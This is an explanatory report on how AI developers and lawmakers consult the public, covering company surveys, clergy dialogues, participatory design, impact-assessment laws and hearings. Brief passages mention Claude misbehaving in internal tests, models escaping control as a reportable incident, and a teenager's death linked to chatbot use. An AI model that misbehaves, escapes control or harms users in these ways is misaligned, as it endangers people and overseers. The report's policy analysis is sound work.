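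The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published a research dataset of some 15,000 criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 requests. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to include the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. A condensed version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, and it omits both of these demands. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

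Even the full version gives a new objection little chance to gather support, because only its author saw or rated it. The survey also covered small groups poorly. Although it had a thousand participants, only about 17 judged each request, so a group making up 1% of participants had an 84% chance (0.99^17) of having nobody among those 17.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss online how chatbots should behave. Unlike a ranking task, the discussions let participants hear arguments before answering. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could seem human, or draw on past conversations to improve its replies, provided that users knew. But the discussions again measured support for general proposals, and Meta still decided what to do about each one.

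### Clergy and scholars at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic moved from sampling the public to consulting people it chose for their knowledge of moral traditions. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wanted to learn how good character forms and to get ideas for Claude's constitution, which by then had become a detailed description of the values and behaviour it wanted Claude to have.

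Invitations to Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers depended partly on connections. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, got his through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, got an email. Around 15 Christian thinkers met the company in late March, and a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants.

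Green thought the company was sincere but said participants had been left with "a question of what do we do with this information". Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubted it was worth trying to work out executives' intentions and preferred to judge companies by their actions and business incentives.

Anthropic has so far traced one specific change to a single conversation, a session on neuroscience and character in which participants kept returning to mentors who act as an external conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and it misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. Anthropic is still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. An engineer might have had the idea anyway, but few public-input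 exercises have produced a specific change that a company traced to a specific conversation.

Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people building AI, argues in an essay that Anthropic sought advice on forming Claude's character but gave far less thought to how Claude affects its users' character. The essay's writer asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, and Clark said the company had not measured that. Religious schools and seminaries have long experience of teaching people to judge for themselves, so some of the guests could have helped with this question if Anthropic had asked them.

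As far as the published accounts show, other believers hadn't authorized any of these guests to speak for them. Anthropic can therefore use the guests' ideas but couldn't claim that Sikhs, for example, had approved the way Claude answers questions about their religion.

### Why general preferences miss particular releases

These exercises have changed rules, wording and at least one line of research. There is no public sign that any of them delayed or stopped a release, and their design makes such an effect unlikely. If the city buying the AI complaints line had first surveyed 1,000 residents, nearly all would have agreed that the line should treat disabled callers fairly. The developer could have adopted that principle in good faith and still launched a system that cuts off people who stammer, because nobody in the survey had called the line.

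People also agree more readily on principles than on cases. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes on their statements, which typically split about seven to one. That is unsurprising for statements such as "AI should be respectful". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on PRISM, a collection of 1,500 English speakers' preferences about replies from AI models, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It calls the consensus behind a single aligned model an illusion and finds open controversy over matters such as how human a chatbot should seem. Both findings can be true, since two people who want a respectful chatbot may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful.

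OpenAI's survey used concrete replies, which avoided some of this vagueness. But OpenAI chose the requests and used earlier models to write the replies. Participants compared single replies, so a fault that develops over months of conversation could not appear. Participants also judged each issue by itself. OpenAI gave the example of people who rate erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

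Its wellbeing council later raised the same concerns about adult mode. Survey participants had supported erotica for consenting adults in principle, while the council was judging an actual plan, so both groups could have been right. A person can consistently support erotica for adults and object to releasing it with an unreliable age check, but only someone who knows about the age check can raise that objection.

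General preferences are more useful as a standard for later tests. Hitzig and colleagues used their participants' criteria to score replies from several GPT-5 models. On new replies, the higher score matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. If OpenAI ran such a test on every candidate model, preferences from an old survey could reveal a problem with a new release. The test would still cover only the subjects in the original requests. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a higher score is not always better, because participants' wishes can conflict with safety.

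*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on decentralised technology, says that companies have explored democratic input but not meaningfully adopted it, and that they have no strong incentive to share control. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was investing in such input. The changes companies have adopted suggest that "not meaningfully" is a fair description of public control over models but slightly harsh about public influence on their content.

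### Participatory design in practice

Participatory design should give people more power, because they help to make a particular system instead of commenting on models in general. In most projects that call themselves participatory, however, they have little more power than survey respondents. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, by Delgado and colleagues, reviewed 80 projects, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities about narrow details of implementation, according to the summary in *To be truly participative*. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder to examine power in AI projects, and *To be truly participative* places most current practice on the ladder's informing and consultation rungs.

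Delgado and colleagues don't rank their modes of participation from worst to best, and they argue that projects need not aim to hand over complete ownership. A hospital's patients may want a say in what an AI system does without wanting to maintain it. But a project should tell people which kind of participation it offers, since someone who expects a vote and gets a questionnaire has reason to feel cheated.

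In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how projects find their participants. They collected 37 projects, chosen for variety, and interviewed five researchers, four of them academics. The projects mostly recruited people who would use a system to make decisions or people who supplied and labelled its data. The people a system makes decisions about were easier to leave out. For example, one project excluded patients from the design of a tool for healthcare workers, partly because patients were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool.

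Researchers usually initiated contact, most often through an organisation. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. These worked, but one interviewee warned that "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Contacting strangers was less reliable. One researcher's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits, and none agreed to collaborate. Another interviewee regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders whose inclusion could have added years to the study, mostly because of ethics approval and other procedures. That researcher thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing.

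Three of the five interviewees said the tools they had made for nonprofits were no longer in use, because researchers had moved to other universities or a nonprofit had changed how it collected data, making the algorithm obsolete. One collaboration broke down just before launch, although the nonprofit's chief executive had initially been enthusiastic. Some partners still benefited from funding, better records or more credibility with government. Kim and colleagues arranged the five interviews through their own contacts, so the results can't establish a failure rate, and they did not interview the communities. The interviews do suggest that the projects that involve people most closely often lack the money and staff to keep a system running, while companies with plenty of both rarely involve people so closely.

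A few projects try to give communities authority that lasts beyond the design stage. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are building a system for reporting crises by voice. They plan to have community councils oversee its data use, updates and deployment decisions, which would give the councils much more authority than consultation does. *To be truly participative*, whose author works on the project, calls such efforts early experiments and reports that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

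### Failures that affected people named

Some researchers have asked members of a particular group to assess what models produce, which is closer to testing than to a survey. For *I wouldn't say offensive but...* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability. Participants rarely called its replies blatantly offensive, but they objected to familiar stereotypes that a filter for insults would probably miss, such as the disabled person whose purpose is to inspire everyone else, or the able-bodied rescuer.

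Image models had similar faults. In *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024) showed generated pictures to 25 people with disabilities in eight focus groups. Participants found that the models repeatedly produced a few reductive images of each disability, and suggested that a model should offer several varied pictures for each request. They didn't always agree on what good representation looked like, so a developer that consulted only one of them could have made changes that others objected to.

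For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) asked 36 people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan to assess AI-generated pictures of their cultures. Participants described models that failed to depict things they knew well, treated the region's dominant cultures as the default and repeated outsiders' clichés. People who knew the streets depicted objected that the models made them look poorer and dustier than they are, a flaw that a standard test might miss if it checked only whether a picture contained a street and some people.

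All three teams included researchers at Google, so their findings could easily reach developers there. The papers end with recommendations, but they don't document a change to any model. They also lacked matched groups of outsiders, so they can't show how many of these faults other people would have noticed. They contributed descriptions of faults that were detailed enough for a developer to test for them. The blind people who tried GPT-4's image descriptions before release achieved more, partly because OpenAI was still working on the product and had arranged the pilot itself.

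Other studies have tried to turn local knowledge into material that developers can use directly. Peter and Devlin describe one by Aakanksha and colleagues (2024), in which paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 900 harmful prompts and marked harms specific to their region. In another, Bergman and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with 44 people to draw up rules for chatbots. Participants had time to debate and seem to have been paid well, but the researchers merged their views into general principles. One was that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally", which is good advice for a customer-service bot but not for a video game character.

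### Objections to participation, and replies

Critics of these efforts often call them "participation-washing", a term that Sloane and colleagues (2022) applied to projects that look inclusive but give communities no real influence. Even when the questions are sensible, consultation can do harm because a company can cite it to justify a decision it had already made. Green replied on Anthropic's behalf that religious thinkers would quickly spot insincerity and that the backlash would be hard to recover from. The risk of backlash offers some protection, but a sincere company can also ignore what it hears. A better safeguard would be to publish every substantial request with the company's decision and reasons, as OpenAI partly did in 2025. Outsiders could then see whether the company accepted only the requests that were easy to grant.

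A second complaint is about labour. Much of what counts as participation in AI is labelling data, which companies often outsource to poorly paid workers. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that unrealistic workloads and strict quality checks can lead to unpaid overtime. The pressure also makes the labels less reliable, since workers learn to give the answers they think the client expects. A developer could recruit labellers from 20 countries and still get answers that mostly reflect its own opinions. Higher pay would help only if the developer also stopped penalising labellers for honest disagreement. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations need money for staff and coordination as well as for the individuals who attend.

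Labelling can also serve the people who do it. Kim and colleagues describe a campaign in which workers pooled data on pay set by an algorithm so they could investigate its effects. The workers had their own use for the results, so their work was not a free service to a developer.

Consultation takes time even when it is well paid, and the groups that companies most need to hear from are often small. If six developers each released four models a year and consulted the same disability charity about every one, the charity would receive a request about once a fortnight. Communities that have dealt with researchers before may be weary. An interviewee from a nonprofit told Kim and colleagues that "you're always working in the wake of" whatever the university has done to a community.

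Longer relationships reduce the burden, because a charity that has already explained its members' needs doesn't have to start again for each model. Companies could also share what they learn. OpenAI has published its survey data, which a competitor could use without surveying the participants again. Sharing works best for lasting problems, such as stereotypes, and less well for faults in one company's product.

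It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. *To be truly participative* acknowledges that age, gender and ethnicity affect who attends a meeting and whose opinion carries weight there. The leader a company finds most easily may be the one who speaks the best English or has the most comfortable relations with government. Elections help where an organisation holds them. Elsewhere, a developer can consult people who are likely to disagree and record their disagreement. It can also limit what it claims. A single deaf tester can show that a product fails for her without being an elected representative, but her satisfaction with a repair doesn't show that deaf people in general accept it.

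The hardest objection to answer concerns scale. Participation draws on knowledge of a particular place or task, and a general-purpose model isn't tied to either. Peter and Devlin reply that developers should stop trying to settle one set of values for everyone, and that communities should adapt models to specific uses instead. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters, which needs to treat every party fairly, with one that plays a character in a game, which may need to be rude. The organisation that deploys a model usually knows who uses it and whom it affects, so it can find participants more easily than the original developer can.

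That answer leaves some decisions with the developer. A community can adjust a model's tone for its own purposes, but it may be unable to supply missing knowledge of its language or repair a weakness shared by every version. It also cannot undo the developer's choice of training data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggests also accommodating disagreement by letting models adapt to each user's preferences. This may suit disputes about how chatty a model should be, but it does nothing for people who are affected by a model but don't use it, and it could make matters worse for them. For example, a landlord's personalised model might become more willing to help write a damaging reference, and the tenant would have no settings to adjust to prevent this.

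## What impact assessments and consultation duties achieve

Tenants and job applicants can't make a company consult them, but a legislature can require an organisation to study whom a project might harm before going ahead, and to ask those people what they think. Most laws that apply to AI require at most the study and leave consultation optional.

Compulsory impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the likely effects of a major project, such as a dam, before they approve it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency could therefore approve a damaging project if it had described the damage honestly. Most AI impact assessments have the same limit, so their effect depends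 heavily on who supplies the information and whether anyone has to respond to it.

### How an assessment proceeds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, adopted a form for recording these assessments and put it out for comment. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* explainer (2026) describes each part of the form. Suppose the city buying the AI complaints line is in the EU and its staff follow the form in order.

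Staff first decide whether they need an assessment, and they can overlook affected people at this point. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes one institution's plan to record COVID-19 symptoms among its staff and their households. The institution decided against a full assessment after answering that the data did not concern vulnerable people, although some households could well have included children.

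If the city goes ahead, staff describe the system, its purposes and the data it uses. This step helps some people who are affected by the system but don't use it. The GDPR protects data subjects, the people the data describe, so the city has to consider the neighbours callers complain about as well as the callers. But a deaf resident who can't use the line leaves no data in it, and staff could finish the description without thinking of her.

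Staff then use evidence about the alternatives to judge whether the system is necessary and proportionate. The city might find that it would do better to hire two more inspectors. This is the best point in the process to object to the whole project.

Staff then list the risks. Some arise even if the system works as planned, for example when a malicious neighbour phones every day and pushes someone's address up the inspectors' list. Others arise when something goes wrong, such as a leak of recordings or a line that hangs up on callers who pause. Staff usually multiply each risk's likelihood by its severity, propose remedies and then score the risk again. An average across all callers can mislead them. If one caller in 200 stammers, a fault that cuts off those callers will look rare, even though it ruins most of their calls. The form lets staff adjust a score for vulnerable groups, but they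 have to know which groups are at risk.

The form's space for the views of data subjects or their representatives comes after the list of risks. The EDPB recommends reading the whole form before starting, so a careful team could speak to residents much earlier, but a team that fills it in from top to bottom will show them a finished list.

The form also requires less follow-up on residents' views than on advice from the city's data protection officer. Staff must record the officer's advice and what they did about it. For residents, staff record the views they collected and how residents took part, or explain why residents did not, but the form has no space to say what staff did about those views. The city then abandons the project, consults the regulator, proceeds, or proceeds with conditions, and explaining the choice is optional. A completed form could therefore show that residents were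 consulted without showing whether anyone considered their views.

### How often organisations ask

Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires an organisation to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", subject to the protection of commercial interests (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaching its assessment duties, including the duty to seek views. But "where appropriate" gives organisations a lot of discretion. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) point out that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough, and that regulators don't oversee every assessment.

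The clearest figures come from the EU's own institutions, which follow a similar law. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) covers 79 of their assessments. Only three documented any consultation with data subjects' representatives, while 45 documented advice from a data protection officer. In 37, the institution had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, often because it relied too much on methods designed for information security.

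Some institutions may have consulted people without recording it. The sample also excluded cases that institutions had referred to the supervisor, which are probably the riskiest and might have involved more consultation. It covers only public bodies, so it doesn't show what companies do. But a specialist regulator oversees these bodies, so there is little reason to expect that a private developer would have done much better under the same wording.

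The 2020 survey shows what assessments can miss when institutions don't consult the people affected. Several institutions had assessed security cameras on buildings along likely routes for political demonstrations. Some listed the demonstrators as a possible security risk, but almost none mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating. One data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal that has no direct impact" on people's lives. Consulting even one protester could have corrected that view, though the institution would still have been free to keep its cameras.

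### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act requires a second assessment, which covers effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, reprinted in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, certain organisations must complete one before they first use a high-risk system. They list the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms to each, arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if the harms occur. They then send the results to a regulator.

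They don't have to speak to any of the groups on the list. *Recital 96*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, says only that they "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups. The assessment was a compromise. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, recounts that the European Commission left it out of its first proposal, the European Parliament added it and member states then contested it. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments and wanted a public consultation on the official questionnaire for them.

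Article 27 also applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank CVs would normally be outside it, even though the act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. Other provisions require employers to tell workers, and people subject to certain decisions, that they are using such a system, a duty that corresponds to "informing" on Arnstein's ladder.

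An organisation may also rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the system's supplier. This saves work, and a small town may have nobody qualified to write its own. But if the supplier never asked anyone who stammers, every town that uses its assessment will have the same gap.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, along with the other main rules for these high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. ECNL, a nonprofit that works on civic freedoms, warns in its critique *AI Omnibus* that suppliers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules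 apply. The amended law gives them a reason to, because a supplier that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling the same design.

ECNL also complains that EU lawmakers made these changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. According to the regulation's preamble, however, consultations with stakeholders revealed a need for more help with compliance. Consultation can therefore weaken protections as well as strengthen them, particularly if participants who will bear the cost of compliance outnumber those the rules would protect.

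Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Its safety chapter focuses on severe risks and evaluation by outside experts. It mentions dialogue with affected stakeholders as one possible way to monitor a model after release, alongside user feedback and rewards for finding bugs. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although developers can rely on one that the authorities have judged adequate.

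The Omnibus bans systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This may be the most useful change for people who never use AI, even though it gives them no say. The ban also covers a general-purpose image tool if such images are a foreseeable result and the supplier hasn't taken adequate precautions. It took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after users began using Grok to undress strangers in images. A woman in one of those images would probably prefer an enforceable ban to being consulted. Lawmakers could write the ban because the harm was already notorious, which is rarely true of the faults that consultation is meant to find.

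### Canada's questionnaire and a design for health data

Canada's federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since 2020, under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019). A department completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Departments have to publish the results before using a system, so outsiders can at least see what a department thought the risks were.

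The questionnaire gives points for precautions, including consulting people inside and outside government, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims scores 55% of the maximum, which puts it on the third level. The reduction brings it below 50% and onto the second level, where no person has to make the final decision. If the department needed the consultation points to reach 80%, consulting claimants would have helped it remove the human reviewer, even if every claimant had asked for one.

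The points encourage departments to consult people who might otherwise hear nothing. A better rule would award points to departments for showing what they changed, or for explaining why they changed nothing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a stronger process in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for developers who wanted to use medical images from a proposed National Health Service platform. A developer would first describe how its project might cause harm. After an initial check, it would present the project at a workshop where patients and members of the public could ask questions and suggest harms the developer had missed. The developer would revise its assessment, and a data access committee would read the revised version before deciding whether to hand over the images. The developer would then publish the assessment and update it as the project changed.

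In this process, patients would comment before the decision, to people who could refuse the developer data it needed. A published design doesn't show that the process works, and few chatbot developers depend on a public body for their data. But public bodies control other things developers want, including contracts. The city could require a similar workshop before it buys its complaints line.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

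California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report with its risk assessments, how far outside evaluators took part, the languages the model supports and a way for people to contact the company. Because the developer can publish the report on the day of release, the contact route guarantees only that people can object afterwards.

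The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the term covers events such as a catastrophe, stolen model weights that lead to injury, or a model escaping control and hurting someone. It wouldn't obviously cover the death of a teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot, as the Raines allege, and it certainly wouldn't cover a wrongly rejected loan.

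SB 53 helps one group, certain employees of AI developers, to object early. It forbids developers to punish these employees for reporting a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company, which they can use while a model is still in training.

Newer American measures follow the same pattern. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, six companies have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by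 the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a duty to consult the people a model affects.

Even the terms of government review can be confidential. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* urged President Trump to publish a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, which was still confidential. Until it is public, tenants' groups can't know whether it gives them any role.

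| Rule | Who has to act | Must they consult affected people? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations using personal data in high-risk ways | "Where appropriate" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, lenders, some insurers | No, but they may | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | No; dialogue is one option after release | Voluntary, in use |
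| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | No, but it earns points | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No such duty reported | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No such duty reported | Starts in 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No such duty reported | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

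The case for using specialists in red-teaming also applies to laws about catastrophes, so lawmakers have good reason to rely on experts and auditors. But an auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework or a set standard, so an audit probably won't mention mistranslated medical advice if neither of those covers it.

### Who speaks when anyone may

A legislature that wanted to open AI decisions to the public could copy the comment periods and hearings that environmental and planning agencies have run for decades. Researchers have measured who takes part in these processes.

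*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. American agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Records of meetings, letters and calls from before each proposal show that industry had about 84 contacts with the EPA per rule, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Once the EPA opened a proposal to comments, industry still sent around four-fifths of them and public interest groups about 4%.

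The EPA had good reasons to talk to industry, since factory owners knew what came out of their chimneys and what it would cost to clean up. But by the time the public could comment, the agency had spent months or years hearing mostly industry's account of what was practical. AI companies have similar reasons to talk to early-access partners, and a comment period for AI models would have the same weakness if it opened after a developer had settled its plans with its customers.

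Local planning meetings have a different imbalance. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick used the minutes of meetings about new housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston, and matched the speakers to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. About 63% of the speakers opposed the housing and 15% supported it. Yet in 2010 Massachusetts voters had voted, by 58% to 42%, to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

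A difference in motivation alone can produce such a result. Suppose a development would seriously bother 500 of a town's 10,000 residents and slightly please the rest. If a fifth of the opponents and one in 200 of the supporters attend the meeting, there will be 100 opponents and about 48 supporters in the room, so about two-thirds of those present will object to a development that 95% of the town would like.

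An unrepresentative planning hearing can still help officials find harms, because the residents who attend know things about traffic and drainage that a proportional sample would miss. Officials go wrong when they treat the views expressed there as a vote. They also can't hear from the people who would have moved into the new homes, because nobody yet knows who they are. A hearing about whether AI models should describe faces might similarly miss people who would benefit, attracting privacy campaigners but few of the blind people who wanted the feature.

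Moving a hearing online makes it easier to attend but doesn't necessarily change who speaks. When Massachusetts towns met by video during the pandemic, Einstein, Glick and colleagues found in *Still Muted* (2023) that the speakers were about as unrepresentative as before. Organisations can also fake written comments. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. Language models have since made it much cheaper to produce large numbers of comments that all sound different.

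### Whether participation improves the result

Unequal participation might still be better than none. The broadest evidence comes from *Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 305 published case studies of environmental decisions. It scored each case on how the authorities involved people and how well the resulting decision protected the environment. Decisions tended to be more protective where participants had intensive discussions and real influence over the outcome. The participants' own attitudes to the environment also mattered.

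The cases weren't an experiment. Officials may share power more readily when a dispute is mild, and researchers may prefer to write about processes that went well. Protective decisions can also fail during implementation, which Jager, Newig and colleagues examined in *Pathways to Implementation* (2020). But the findings give developers some reason to share influence instead of only collecting opinions, and to care who takes part. If a company consults only people eager for its product, participation could make its decisions less cautious.

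### From dams to models

Officials planning a dam can map the valley it will flood, then identify and consult the households there. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the people affected in the same way, because who they are depends on what millions of users decide to do with the model. A law that simply required the developer to consult everyone affected would be impossible to obey, and companies would probably try to satisfy it with a web form.

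An organisation that puts a model to a particular use can identify the people this affects, which supports the AI Act's decision to assign the fundamental-rights assessment to such organisations. The argument applies just as well to the employers that Article 27 leaves out, since they have the addresses of the applicants they rejected. Data centres affect people who live nearby, so existing planning procedures can reach those residents even if they never learn which models run there.

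Only the developer can repair faults in the model itself, but these organisations' assessments could help reveal them. If 50 towns reported that the same model cut off callers who stammer, the developer would know about the problem before the next version only if someone collected the reports.

The timing of these assessments carries over less well to AI. Engineers design a dam once and it stands for generations, so a two-year assessment is short by comparison. An AI model may be out of date before such a study is finished. When releases are frequent, it makes more sense for a developer to update one assessment when something important changes than to start a new one for each release. Developers could save longer studies for choices they can't easily undo, such as what to train on.

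### Features that give consultation force

Canada's Mackenzie Valley pipeline inquiry heard objections before the government had approved the project and helped objectors hire their own experts, which most AI consultations don't do. The government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to lead the inquiry in 1974. He arranged public money for Indigenous and environmental groups and travelled to 35 communities to hear from nearly 1,000 people. *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (Berger, 1977) recommended a ten-year delay so that Indigenous land claims could be settled first, and the companies did not build the pipeline. The inquiry was not the only reason, since the national energy regulator also rejected the project in favour of another route.

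Consultation probably matters most when it happens early, because later participants have to work with what earlier ones agreed. Companies could publish a list of the organisations they consulted before fixing a model's purpose, much as the EPA's files let researchers count contacts with industry. Such a list would cost little and reveal no trade secrets if it gave only names and subjects. It wouldn't correct an imbalance by itself, but journalists and regulators could use it to point one out.

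Funding helps people attend consultations when they have no commercial reason to go. A tenants' association has to take time away from its other work to attend, whereas a company can treat a lobbyist's time as a business expense. Funding works best when it covers independent advice as well as travel, since participants who don't understand a system can only comment on what the developer chooses to explain. Funders can also gain influence over the groups they pay, so it would be safer to have a public body distribute money from a levy on developers than to have developers pay groups directly.

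A duty to respond makes it harder to ignore what people said. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment, so officials have to read the comments. The duty also favours people who can write comments that a court would consider significant, usually with a lawyer's help. For AI, a regulator could require short public answers to objections from a chosen panel as well as to those that arrive by post. Under ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), organisers should similarly be open about why the result may differ from what participants wanted.

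That framework draws on a trial with the social platform Discord, which was building models to detect abuse and harassment. ECNL credits the trial's success largely to support from the company's chief legal officer and to direct contact with engineers, not just with the public policy staff who usually deal with outsiders. This is the organisers' own account, and it doesn't measure how the models changed. But it fits the rest of the evidence, since an objection is more likely to change a product if it reaches someone who can change it.

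The strongest feature of these duties is the power to hold up a decision. Kaminski and Malgieri describe how Seattle's departments need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A seven-member working group, with at least five members from organisations that represent heavily watched communities, assesses how each request would affect civil liberties. The group can only advise, but it does so while the council can still refuse. Many other community boards lack even that connection to a decision. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a national study of police advisory boards that cast doubt on whether many of them were useful.

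Delay also harms people. Boston's homeowners were able to obstruct housing that others needed, and a panel that could block a model indefinitely might keep a useful tool from people waiting for it. Limiting the panel's power would reduce this danger. For example, it might be allowed to postpone a release for 30 days if it identified a specific harm, after which the developer could go ahead if it published an explanation. OpenAI's wellbeing council probably would have met that standard, because its members named specific dangers in adult mode, but the testers who had vague doubts about GPT-4o might not have.
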